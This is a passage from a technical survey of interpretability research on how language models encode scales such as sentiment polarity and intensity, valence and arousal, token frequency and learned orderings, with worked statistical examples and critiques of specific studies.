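Even polarity may need more than one dimension. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared positive and negative accounts of the same event. GPT-4o wrote a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. It wrote each outcome in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), producing 3,536 texts.

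For each event and style, Du and colleagues subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive text. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, which they tested on 33 other events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

The average difference for the new events agreed almost perfectly with the shared direction, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. But the shared direction captured only 0.172 to 0.301 of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Removing the shared part left 0.833 to 0.909 of the length. This range follows from the previous one because squared lengths add. If the shared part accounts for 0.2 of the squared length, the rest accounts for 0.8, and its length is √0.8, or about 0.89 of the original.

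Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose each difference has a squared length of 1, of which 0.2 lies along the shared direction and 0.8 points in a direction unrelated to that of any other difference. When we average n differences, the shared part stays the same, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and their squared length falls to about 0.8/n. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is then

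√(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/n)).

| Differences averaged | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.96 |
| 132 | 0.99 |

The last row matches the number of held-out differences for tone or for audience, which come from 33 events in four styles each. The measured cosines are a little lower than 0.99, probably because the unrelated parts are not fully independent. For example, the four versions of an event share its subject matter. If they shared everything except the style, there would effectively be only 33 independent differences, and the cosine would be about 0.94.

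A cosine of 0.96 between averages therefore doesn't mean that sentiment in each text lies almost entirely along one line. Still, 20 percent is a large share, since a random direction in a 4,000-dimensional space would capture about 0.025 percent.

Neither figure measures how well the shared direction tracks sentiment strength. Suppose the shared direction is (1, 0, 0), a mildly positive and a mildly negative text differ by (1, 2, 0), and a rave and a scathing attack differ by (3, 0, 6). The shared direction captures 20 percent of the squared length of each difference, but it separates the mild pair by 1 and the strong pair by 3. It could therefore grade sentiment perfectly while leaving out most of each difference.

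After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still use what remained to identify the tone or audience of texts about new events more accurately than with shuffled labels. They also steered Llama with the part of each tone direction perpendicular to the shared one. The steered outputs won 92.8 percent of blind comparisons for the intended tone, and 98.7 percent of outputs kept the requested polarity.

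Two of the four tones Du and colleagues studied, enthusiastic and restrained, differ in how strongly a text expresses its sentiment. If the shared direction measures strength of expression, positive and negative texts should be further apart along it when they are enthusiastic than when they are restrained. Du and colleagues treated the tones as unordered categories, so their results don't show whether this is true. The steering results do suggest that some of the difference between enthusiasm and restraint lies outside the polarity direction.

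### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two numbers. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how stirred up the person is. Anger is unpleasant with high arousal, sadness is unpleasant with low arousal, excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and relief is pleasant with low arousal. Valence corresponds to the polarity of sentiment, and arousal is an obvious candidate for its intensity. Several studies in 2026 looked for valence and arousal in language models.

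Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they collected short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, covering 171 emotions in all. They derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations, applied PCA to the vectors, and interpreted the first principal component as valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that this component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and that the second component correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

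Van der Ben and colleagues repeated this in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories for every emotion without naming it, then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories to get a vector. To remove general features of language, they subtracted the part of each vector along the main components of 40 neutral texts. Their PCA did not use the human ratings, which is a strength of the method. They reported the best of 31 or 40 layers, but with 171 emotions, this selection is unlikely to explain correlations of about 0.8.

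Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used a more supervised method to find axes for valence and arousal. They started with GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that people had labeled as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for comments with that emotion. They then asked the model itself to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words, and used ridge regression on the principal components to find axes that predicted these ratings. In Llama 3.1-8B, the fitted axes had correlations of 0.97 with valence and 0.87 with arousal.

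Those two figures measure how well the axes fit the 27 emotions used to find them. As an independent test, Sun and colleagues gave the model 44,728 single English words and compared the words' positions along the axes with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer.

| Study | Model | Items compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
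| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 emotions | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 emotions | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Valence is much easier to recover than arousal in every row. The arousal correlations for Apertus and Gemma were 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. The valence correlations changed much less. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain clearer signs of arousal. In Sun and colleagues' data, the first principal component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Single words are also a hard test, because how arousing a word is can depend heavily on its context.

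An axis can correlate highly with valence ratings without grading strength. If an axis put all pleasant words above all unpleasant ones but ordered the words within each group at random, its rank correlation with the ratings would be 0.75 for groups of equal size. Sun and colleagues found 0.69 for their valence axis, slightly less than perfect sorting by polarity would give without any information about strength.

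Their axis probably still captures some grading within the pleasant and unpleasant halves. Without any, it would have to put about 96 percent of the words on the correct side of neutral to reach a correlation of 0.69. That is implausible for a list of 44,728 words, many of which must be close to neutral. More likely, most of the errors are among nearly neutral words, and strongly pleasant and unpleasant words lie farther from neutral. Separate correlations for pleasant and unpleasant words would show how much order there is within each half.

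*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports a low-dimensional emotion subspace that generalized across eight datasets in five languages. Sofroniew and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts, not that models feel emotions. *Do bots feel bad?* asks whether the component they labeled as valence plays the role of valence.

### Does arousal measure intensity?

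Arousal and intensity differ in people. Grief is more intense than sadness, but a grieving person may be just as still as a sad one. Whether arousal and intensity coincide in a model depends partly on how emotions are arranged in the plane of valence and arousal. Psychologists have proposed two arrangements.

In the older circumplex model, emotions form a circle around a neutral center, with valence and arousal as the axes. If the circle has a radius of 1, then valence² + arousal² = 1. The most pleasant and most unpleasant emotions have an arousal of 0, halfway between calm and activated, and the most arousing emotion has a valence of 0. Arousal therefore can't measure how strongly positive or negative an emotion is. If intensity means distance from neutral in the plane, every emotion on the circle is equally intense.

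In the newer arrangement, the emotions form a V with neutral at the bottom. Arousal rises as valence moves to either side of neutral, as an intensity direction should. The positions of "good", "awesome", "bad" and "horrible" in the first section's table form the same shape.

Sun and colleagues report that the 27 emotions form a circle. They fitted a circle to the emotions and divided the average distance from its center by the standard deviation of those distances, so a higher ratio means a neater ring. The highest ratios were 4.08 for Llama 3.1-8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a whole disk have a ratio of about 2.83, so Llama's emotions look somewhat ring-like, but the ratios for the two Qwen models are weak evidence of a circle.

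In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used the GoEmotions dataset to study how Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B represent emotions. For each pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart from the model's activations, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They then placed the emotions on a two-dimensional map that matched these distances as closely as possible. The emotions formed a V, with neutral near the bottom, positive emotions on one arm and negative emotions on the other.

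To test the map, Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled it to fit people's ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotions, and compared the fit with those of 2,000 maps with shuffled labels. The fit was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. This is good evidence that the map is related to the ratings as a whole, but weaker evidence about arousal, because a good match on valence could make the fit significant almost by itself.

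The flat map also leaves out most of the differences between emotions. In Gemma, the classifiers averaged more than 90 percent accuracy at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart. Twenty emotions can differ in at most 19 dimensions, and Choi and Weber estimated that the distances were spread over about 17. The V therefore covers only a small part of the structure. Choi and Weber describe its curvature as modest and find that straight directions approximate it well.

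Steering can also distinguish the two arrangements. Sun and colleagues steered Llama along each axis as it responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts, then used a separate model to rate the valence and arousal of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the changes at the greatest steering strength.

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
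| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Pushing the model towards either pleasant or unpleasant emotion made its text more arousing, consistent with a V-shaped relationship between pleasantness and arousal. Pushing it towards pleasant emotion raised arousal about as much as pushing it along the arousal axis itself. Sun and colleagues point out that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. The increase may therefore come from the words in the responses, even if the model's activations don't form a V.

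The last two rows of the table support a partly separate arousal axis, since pushing along it changed arousal while leaving valence nearly unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that emotional intensity can vary independently of positive or negative tone. But a scorer that measures arousal can't distinguish a more intense emotion from a more agitated one, whereas half-scales could. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" increase in both intensity and arousal, so either kind of axis would put them in order. Only an intensity axis should reliably place "grief" above "sadness", or "blissful" above "content". GoEmotions has separate labels for sadness and grief, so the existing emotion vectors could be used for a first test.

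## Frequency: how common a word is, and words such as rarely and often

"Frequency" can refer to two scales. One is how often a token occurs in text, where "the" is far more common than "scorching". The other is part of the meaning of words such as "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always", which describe how often something happens. A word can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, "frequently" describes something that happens often, but the word itself is fairly rare. In the Reddit posts that Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) used for *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, it appears 52 times, compared with 22,818 times for "very".

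### Why common tokens should lie further along a direction

There is a mathematical reason to expect a model to use a direction for token frequency, whereas for most scales this is purely an empirical question.

A model holds a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation h with each output embedding w, which gives that token's logit. Suppose the model first adds a constant vector b to h. The logit of token v is then

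(h + b)·w_v = h·w_v + b·w_v,

so every token gains b·w_v whatever the context. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by their sum, Z.

Training rewards a model for matching the true probabilities. If the context carries no information about the next token, the best prediction for each token is its share of the training text, f_v. Suppose h contributes nothing in that case. Then exp(b·w_v)/Z has to equal f_v, and taking logarithms gives

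b·w_v = log f_v + log Z.

Since log Z is the same for every token, b·w_v must equal log frequency plus a constant. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so a token 100 times as common as another has a dot product with b that is about 4.6 higher. Tokens that make up 1 in 20, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 of the text would therefore be equally spaced. Dividing a token's dot product by the length of b gives its position along a unit vector. For frequency, we can predict the spacing of tokens as well as their order, which we can't do for warm, hot and scorching.

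Output embeddings are stored weights, though, not activations. The derivation concerns tokens the model might produce next and does not imply that the activation for a word the model has just read contains that word's frequency.

### The bias vector in BERT and GPT-2

BERT and GPT-2 each have a vector like b, a learned bias added in the last normalization step, which rescales the activation just before it is compared with the output embeddings. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed this vector and averaged the models' predictions over 5,000 web texts. They compared these averages with the word frequencies in the training text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

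| Model | Divergence with the bias | Divergence without it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, every model gave too little probability to common words and too much to rare ones. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of the bias with a token's output embedding had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. This is strong evidence that the bias direction orders tokens by frequency, because Kobayashi and colleagues took the direction from the model's weights and didn't fit it to frequencies. However, a rank correlation doesn't test whether the tokens are spaced as predicted.

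The direction also changed when word frequencies in the training text changed. After further training on abstracts of machine learning papers, its rank correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The bias matters much less in the larger GPT-2 models. Removing it during text generation raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human writing, from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Larger models must match word frequencies mainly by some other means.

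### Frequency without a special vector

The average activation can do the job of b. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) averaged the logarithm of a token's probability over many contexts. If h̄ is the average of the final activations, this gives approximately

log(average probability of v) ≈ h̄·w_v − constant.

The approximation replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which works only if the token's probability doesn't vary too much between contexts. Suppose a person's name has a probability of 0.1 in the 1 percent of contexts that are about that person, and one in a million elsewhere. Its average probability is about one in 1,000, but averaging the logarithms gives about one in 900,000, so the direction would place the name among much rarer tokens.

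To test the formula, Cho and colleagues used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability from its output embedding. The adjusted R² (R² with a correction for the number of weights) was 0.892 for GPT-2, 0.893 for GPT-2 XL, 0.856 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.882 for GPT-J. Overfitting can't explain these values, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, and regressions on random targets gave at most 0.001. The fit is as good for GPT-2 XL as for GPT-2, even though GPT-2 XL depends little on its bias vector.

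They also tested the direction by editing token embeddings along it. To make a token r times as likely, they changed its output embedding so that the embedding's value along the fitted direction shifted by log r. They did this for ten random tokens, aiming to make them up to 20 times more or less likely. The typical error was a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. With no edit, the error would be a factor of about 3. In GPT-2, two passages of text were enough to estimate the direction well.

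This shows that the direction controls how often a model produces a token, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents "being a common word" as a property. A token's logit is the dot product of the activation and the token's output embedding, so almost any shift of that embedding along the average activation raises the token's probability. The experimenters also changed one token's stored vector, whereas steering for sentiment or birth years changes an activation.

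### Outlier dimensions, training and the largest component

Newer models seem to use a few unusually large numbers in the final activation. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages.

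Pythia-12b has 36 of these outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, while doing the same to 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. Without the outlier dimensions, the model also predicted a wider range of tokens, 11,116 instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens, and 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions were "the".

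The outlier dimensions work much like b. Their values are large in most contexts, and the output embeddings of common tokens tend to match them, which raises those tokens' logits. When a rare token fits the context better, the other dimensions outweigh this advantage. The mechanism is not universal, since removing the outlier dimensions from OPT-13b and Gemma-9b lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

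Cho and colleagues found that output embeddings reflect token frequency very early in training. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the input embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, which are the vectors the models look up for the tokens they read. Similarities of meaning and grammar settled after about 15 percent of training, but words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together until the end. The two findings are compatible because a direction can order tokens by frequency early on and then account for a growing share of the distances between them, but distances alone can't show that the order follows a straight line.

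Papadimitriou and Prince also found that common words reached their final arrangement sooner, while rare words kept traces of their random starting positions. A token's input embedding generally changes only when the token appears in the training text, so the embeddings of rare words are updated less often.

The direction of greatest variation in a model's activations is not necessarily a frequency direction. In output embeddings, Cho and colleagues found that the top principal components were the ones related to token probability. But in the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance, mostly because of massive activations, which are huge values at a few token positions, often the first. Other work links massive activations to attention sinks, tokens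 that attract attention almost regardless of their content.

PCA on such activations can therefore find the massive values before any scale. Leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more reliable fix is to subtract the component from every activation, as Delisle and Tan did before training their autoencoders. The problem also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 93 to 94 percent of the variance at two earlier layers but only 11 percent at the last.

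### Rarely, sometimes, often, always

There is much less evidence about the meaning of frequency words. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked BERT and RoBERTa models to complete sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". People scored 91 percent. The models almost never chose "rarely" or "often". This might mean that they distinguish the ends of the scale better than the points between, but the test covered only their answers, not their internal representations.

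Lorge and Pierrehumbert looked at activations. Using dictionary definitions and the linguistics literature, they themselves ranked eight adverbs in this order: never, occasionally, sometimes, often, generally, usually, frequently, always. Parts of the order are debatable. For example, something that happens frequently may still happen less than half the time, so "usually" arguably belongs above "frequently". The list did not include "rarely".

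They tried three ways of recovering the order. The first two, Garí Soler and Apidianaki's methods for adjectives, used similarity to the strongest word (here "always") and similarity to a difference vector (here "always" minus "never"). The third measured how an adverb changes an adjective's activation. It subtracted the activation for the adjective alone from the activation for the adjective with the adverb (as in "often bad"), compared the result with "always" minus "never", and averaged over 40 adjectives.

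The table gives Spearman's rho for the frequency adverbs.

| Model | Similarity | Difference | Change in the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| BERT large | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | −0.82 | −0.46 | −0.32 |

The correlation of 0.78 is the strongest evidence for an ordered direction, but it is one of nine results, and the result with the largest absolute value has the wrong sign. The printed values are consistent with rankings of seven words, presumably because "always" served as the reference. Seven words in random order give a correlation of at least 0.78 in absolute value about 5 percent of the time. If BERT large had a clear direction for how often things happen, we would also expect the adverbs' own activations to show some order, but they show none.

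Negation may be part of the trouble, because "always" minus "never" captures the difference between a positive and a negative word as well as between high and low frequency, and negation doesn't help to rank "sometimes" and "often". The difference method did much better, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.96, on Lorge and Pierrehumbert's scale of likelihood, which runs from "maybe" to "definitely" and has no negative word. A vector for "always" minus "occasionally" would avoid the problem.

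The models' answers were also biased towards common words. When Lorge and Pierrehumbert hid the adverb in real Reddit posts, BERT most often predicted "not" or "very", whatever the original word was. In another test, the models completed sentences such as "If it is ___ special, then it is at least sometimes special". "Always" is a correct answer here and also a very common word, so a model could succeed without having learned the order of the scale. Lorge and Pierrehumbert therefore doubted that the models had learned a separate representation of that order.

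Scivetti and colleagues cite the adverb study in their later work on "let alone", but they tested adjectives and measured only output probabilities. So the evidence does not yet identify a direction for the meaning of frequency words. Directional patching would suit the adverbs because their meaning has a natural unit. An experimenter could patch the position of "often", then that of "always", into "It sometimes rains here" and ask the model how many days out of 100 it rains.

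### When an intensity direction is partly a rarity direction

Token frequency can distort the study of other scales because intense words tend to be rare. By the derivation above, the 28-fold gap in frequency between "good" and "awesome" should make the dot product with b about 3.3 higher for "good". Subtracting the output embedding of "good" from that of "awesome" then gives a vector that points partly towards rare words. In GPT-2, the input and output embeddings are the same vectors, so this difference enters the residual stream at the first layer, though this does not establish how much of it remains in later layers.

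Word rarity can also affect the model outputs that researchers use to check a scale. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test, compares grammatical and ungrammatical sentences built from words of different frequencies. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4 percent with common words to 65.8 percent with the rarest, although the grammar was the same. Accuracy did not drop this way on other constructions.

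The simplest check uses each word's position p along the candidate direction, its intensity rating y and the logarithm of its frequency, f. The experimenter predicts p from f by linear regression, does the same for y, and correlates what is left over. The result is the partial correlation, which also follows from the three ordinary correlations:

r(p, y given f) = (r_py − r_pf·r_yf) / √((1 − r_pf²)(1 − r_yf²)).

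Suppose position along a direction correlates at 0.6 with intensity, and rarity correlates at 0.7 with intensity. If position also correlates at 0.8 with rarity, the partial correlation between position and intensity, controlling for rarity, is only 0.09, so position adds almost no information about intensity beyond rarity. If position correlates at just 0.3 with rarity, the partial correlation is 0.57. Using ranks instead of raw values makes this a test of order.

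A more thorough method removes frequency from the activations before looking for an intensity direction. For a set of words with activations xᵢ and log frequencies fᵢ, the regression gives a vector

g = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

which is the average change in activation for each unit of log frequency. The experimenter subtracts g(fᵢ − f̄) from each activation, builds the intensity direction from the results and tests it on held-out words.

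If the words used to fit g differ in intensity as well as rarity, subtracting can remove both differences. Suppose an activation consists of intensity and rarity, with "good" at (1, 1) and "awesome" at (3, 3). Fitting g on these two words and subtracting moves both to (2, 2). If we instead fit g on two nouns with no intensity, a common one at (0, 1) and a rare one at (0, 3), subtracting moves "good" to (1, 2) and "awesome" to (3, 2), which removes only the difference in rarity. Nouns might encode rarity differently from adjectives, so it would be sensible to check that g also predicts the frequency of adjectives without degrees, such as "wooden".

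Regression can remove only the linear effect of log frequency, and it cannot separate two properties that almost always go together. If intensity and rarity had a correlation of 0.95 among the test words, only about 10 percent of the variance in intensity would remain after regressing out rarity. The most informative pairs are those in which the stronger word is also the more common one, because ranking by intensity and ranking by rarity then give opposite orders. Ranking by rarity failed on 15 pairs from the Wilkinson adjective scales. BERT's intensity vector got only 5 pairs wrong in total, so it must have ordered at least 10 of those 15 correctly.

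## Why training might put ordered items on a line, and whether scales share one

A model needs a direction for token frequency because it has to match how often each token occurs, but no similar requirement forces it to order warm, hot and scorching along a line. Singh studied a possible explanation in a much simpler setting, where a network learns to compare neighboring items while keeping its weights small. The network's best solution is to place all the items on a line.

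### Learning an order from neighboring pairs

If hot is hotter than warm, and scorching is hotter than hot, then scorching must be hotter than warm. Psychologists call this transitive inference. People and animals who learn an order by comparing neighbors usually find distant items easier to compare than close ones, even if they have never seen the distant items together. This "symbolic distance effect" makes sense if they compare slightly noisy positions on a mental line. Step-by-step reasoning would produce the opposite effect, since a longer chain gives more chances for error.

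Singh trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters on 10, 15 or 20 meaningless tokens that had a hidden order. In each training example, the network saw two neighboring tokens and had to predict which came first. Fifteen tokens have 14 neighboring pairs, which make 28 examples when each pair is presented both ways round. Singh tested the network on the other 91 pairs. The network could have memorized the 28 answers without learning anything about those other pairs.

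The networks got the neighboring pairs right almost immediately and the distant pairs only later. As they improved on the distant pairs, the items' embeddings moved towards a line. For 15 items, the correlation between rank and position along the first principal component reached 0.96. The networks' confidence, measured as the gap between the logits for the right and wrong answers, also grew with the distance between the items, even when accuracy was already at its maximum.

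The linear arrangement did not last through further training, which lowered both the share of variance along the first component and accuracy on distant pairs. Singh reported every result, including the 0.96, from the point in training where accuracy on distant pairs peaked.

### The minimum-norm argument

Singh's explanation starts from a fixed direction w of length 1, which the network uses to compare items. Each embedding is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to it:

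hᵢ = sᵢw + hᵢ⊥

The network ranks item j above item i if the score sⱼ is higher than sᵢ. Training requires each item's score to exceed the score of the item below it by at least a margin γ. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, favors the solution in which the vectors hᵢ have the smallest total squared length, Σ‖hᵢ‖².

This total equals Σsᵢ² + Σ‖hᵢ⊥‖². The perpendicular parts add length but don't affect any comparison, so in the best solution they are all zero and the items lie on a line.

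That leaves the scores. Their sum of squares is smallest when they average zero, and it then equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs, divided by the number of items. Two items that are three ranks apart must differ by at least 3γ, and similarly for every other pair. Equal gaps of γ bring all the differences to their minimum at once, so the best solution has equal spacing. For five items and a margin of 1, some possible scores are:

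| Scores | Smallest gap | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 10 |
| −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 30 |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (too small) | 2.5 |

The first row is the best solution. Its end items differ by 4 and neighboring items differ by 1, which gives the symbolic distance effect. The argument also explains why Singh's networks never formed a line without weight decay.

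A language model has to predict much more than the outcome of one kind of comparison. The perpendicular part of its activation for "hot" contains all the other information about the word that the model needs, so removing that part would make its predictions worse. For language models, the argument therefore gives a reason to expect that words will be in order along some direction, but not that their whole activations will lie on a line.

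### Why the end items spread out

In Singh's networks, the middle items bunched together and the end items lay further out than they would with equal spacing. Singh argues that this follows from the minimum-norm solution, because a middle item appears in two of the training comparisons and an end item in only one, so moving an end item outwards adds less to the norm.

This does not follow from the problem as stated, whose only solution is equal spacing. In the five-item example, moving the end items from ±2 to ±2.5 raises the sum of squares from 10 to 14.5 without satisfying any further requirement. Moving an end item outwards also raises the sum more than moving any other item outwards by the same distance, because the end items are already furthest from zero.

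The stretching does follow if we replace the fixed margin with a logistic loss, which is closer to how Singh trained the networks. The derivation below does not appear in Singh's paper. Let gₖ = sₖ₊₁ − sₖ be the gap above item k, and suppose training minimizes

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + λΣsᵢ².

A wider gap always lowers the first term, but by less and less. The slope of the loss at a gap g has size p(g) = 1/(1 + e^g), which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so

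2λsᵢ = p(gᵢ₋₁) − p(gᵢ).

The top item has no gap above it and the bottom item has none below, so each has only one of the two terms on the right. If we add up these equations for all the items above gap k, every term cancels except one:

2λ × (sum of the scores above gap k) = p(gₖ).

Adding the equations for all the items shows that the scores sum to zero. The sum of the scores above a gap is therefore largest in the middle, where it includes all the positive scores and none of the negative ones. So p is also largest there, and since p falls as a gap widens, the middle gaps are the smallest.

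With five items and λ = 0.01, the scores are about −4.31, −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 4.31, so the outer gaps are 2.36 and the inner gaps 1.95. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.0001, the gaps are 6.05 and 5.66, proportionally closer to equal spacing. Singh's intuition about the number of comparisons is correct for this loss, which pulls a middle item in both directions but an end item only outwards.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, give an exact formula for a similar model with a squared-error loss. The score of item j out of n is proportional to

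sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)μ),

where item 1 ranks highest. The function sinh grows faster than a straight line as it moves away from zero, so the ends again spread out. The constant μ depends on the penalty and on how far the network treats a pair as a single unit instead of two separate items. Equal spacing appears only as both approach zero. A typical simple network has a value of about 0.15 for the second quantity, which by the formula makes the outer gaps of a five-item scale about 35 percent wider than the inner ones even with no penalty.

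This is another reason not to assume that the gaps between positions match differences in degree. If "scorching" lies unusually far from "hot", the model may represent a large difference in heat, or "scorching" may just be at the end of the scale.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A line forms only under some kinds of training. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on orders of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks generalized from neighboring pairs to distant ones, and their first principal component arranged the pairs by signed distance. When the order changed with every example and the prompt listed the neighboring pairs, the networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They did better than chance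 on a distant pair only if it included an image from one end of the order.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*) asked language models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about new ones given in the prompt, such as invented facts about who is taller than whom. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between items for the familiar orders and fell with distance for the new ones. We would expect that fall if the models were reasoning step by step. The minimum-norm argument is therefore relevant to scales that a model learned during training, as it must have learned the order of "warm", "hot" and "scorching", but not to every order a model can work out.

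Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on neighboring pairs from a ranking of nine sports teams. The models generally ordered distant pairs correctly, and did better on pairs that were further apart or nearer the ends of the ranking. These results fit the theory but don't establish that the teams lie on a line in the models' activations. Cheng and Lippl measured only the models' answers, and activations on a curve could produce the same pattern.

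They also added a contradiction, in which the fourth team beats the fifth, the fifth beats the sixth, and the sixth beats the fourth. No set of scores can satisfy all three results. Their theory predicts that a network will partly memorize the exception, and that its scores may then reverse the order within the loop and even put the third team below the seventh. Some of the fine-tuned models did make systematic errors when comparing a team above the loop with one below it. Ordinary text also contains contradictory comparisons, so a scale learned from it could be mostly in order but have local errors.

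### Digits, months and sizes in Qwen

Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits, months and size adjectives described in the first section. Singh computed principal components and trained linear probes to predict an item's rank, testing each probe on the one item left out of its training. For the digits, the probes' predictions were worse than guessing the average rank at some layers.

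Singh ranks the three scales inconsistently. Digits have the highest reported correlation with a principal component, and Singh says that the model recovers them most cleanly. But Singh also describes the size adjectives as the tightest ordering, and puts them ahead of digits in the summary. This affects Singh's conclusion that the line is cleaner where the order is more clear-cut. Nobody disputes the order of the digits, but people could reasonably disagree about whether "enormous" or "gigantic" is larger. If the size adjectives do come first, that is evidence against this conclusion.

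The probe directions for the three scales were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer. Singh infers that the model has a separate axis for each scale and no general direction for order.

### How a low cosine can mislead

Two random directions in a space with 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.026, so a cosine of 0.2 is not necessarily small. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares the cosines between its probe directions with the range for random vectors, and treats values outside that range as evidence that two properties are related. Singh gives only an upper limit on the cosines, so the three scales could be unrelated or could overlap by several times the chance level.

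Probes trained on so few items are also a poor way to find a shared direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained a probe on activations for 26 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but Cacioli acknowledges that the data did not determine a unique direction. Singh's probes had even fewer items, at most about a dozen.

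A calculation shows how large this problem can be. Suppose two scales of ten items share a direction d. The activation of each item is ayᵢd, where yᵢ is its rank measured from the middle of the scale, plus a part of length L that has nothing in common with any other item. A ridge probe then points along Σyᵢxᵢ, which includes some of every item's individual part. The probe directions for the two scales have a cosine of about

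R / (1 + R), where R = a²Σyᵢ² / L².

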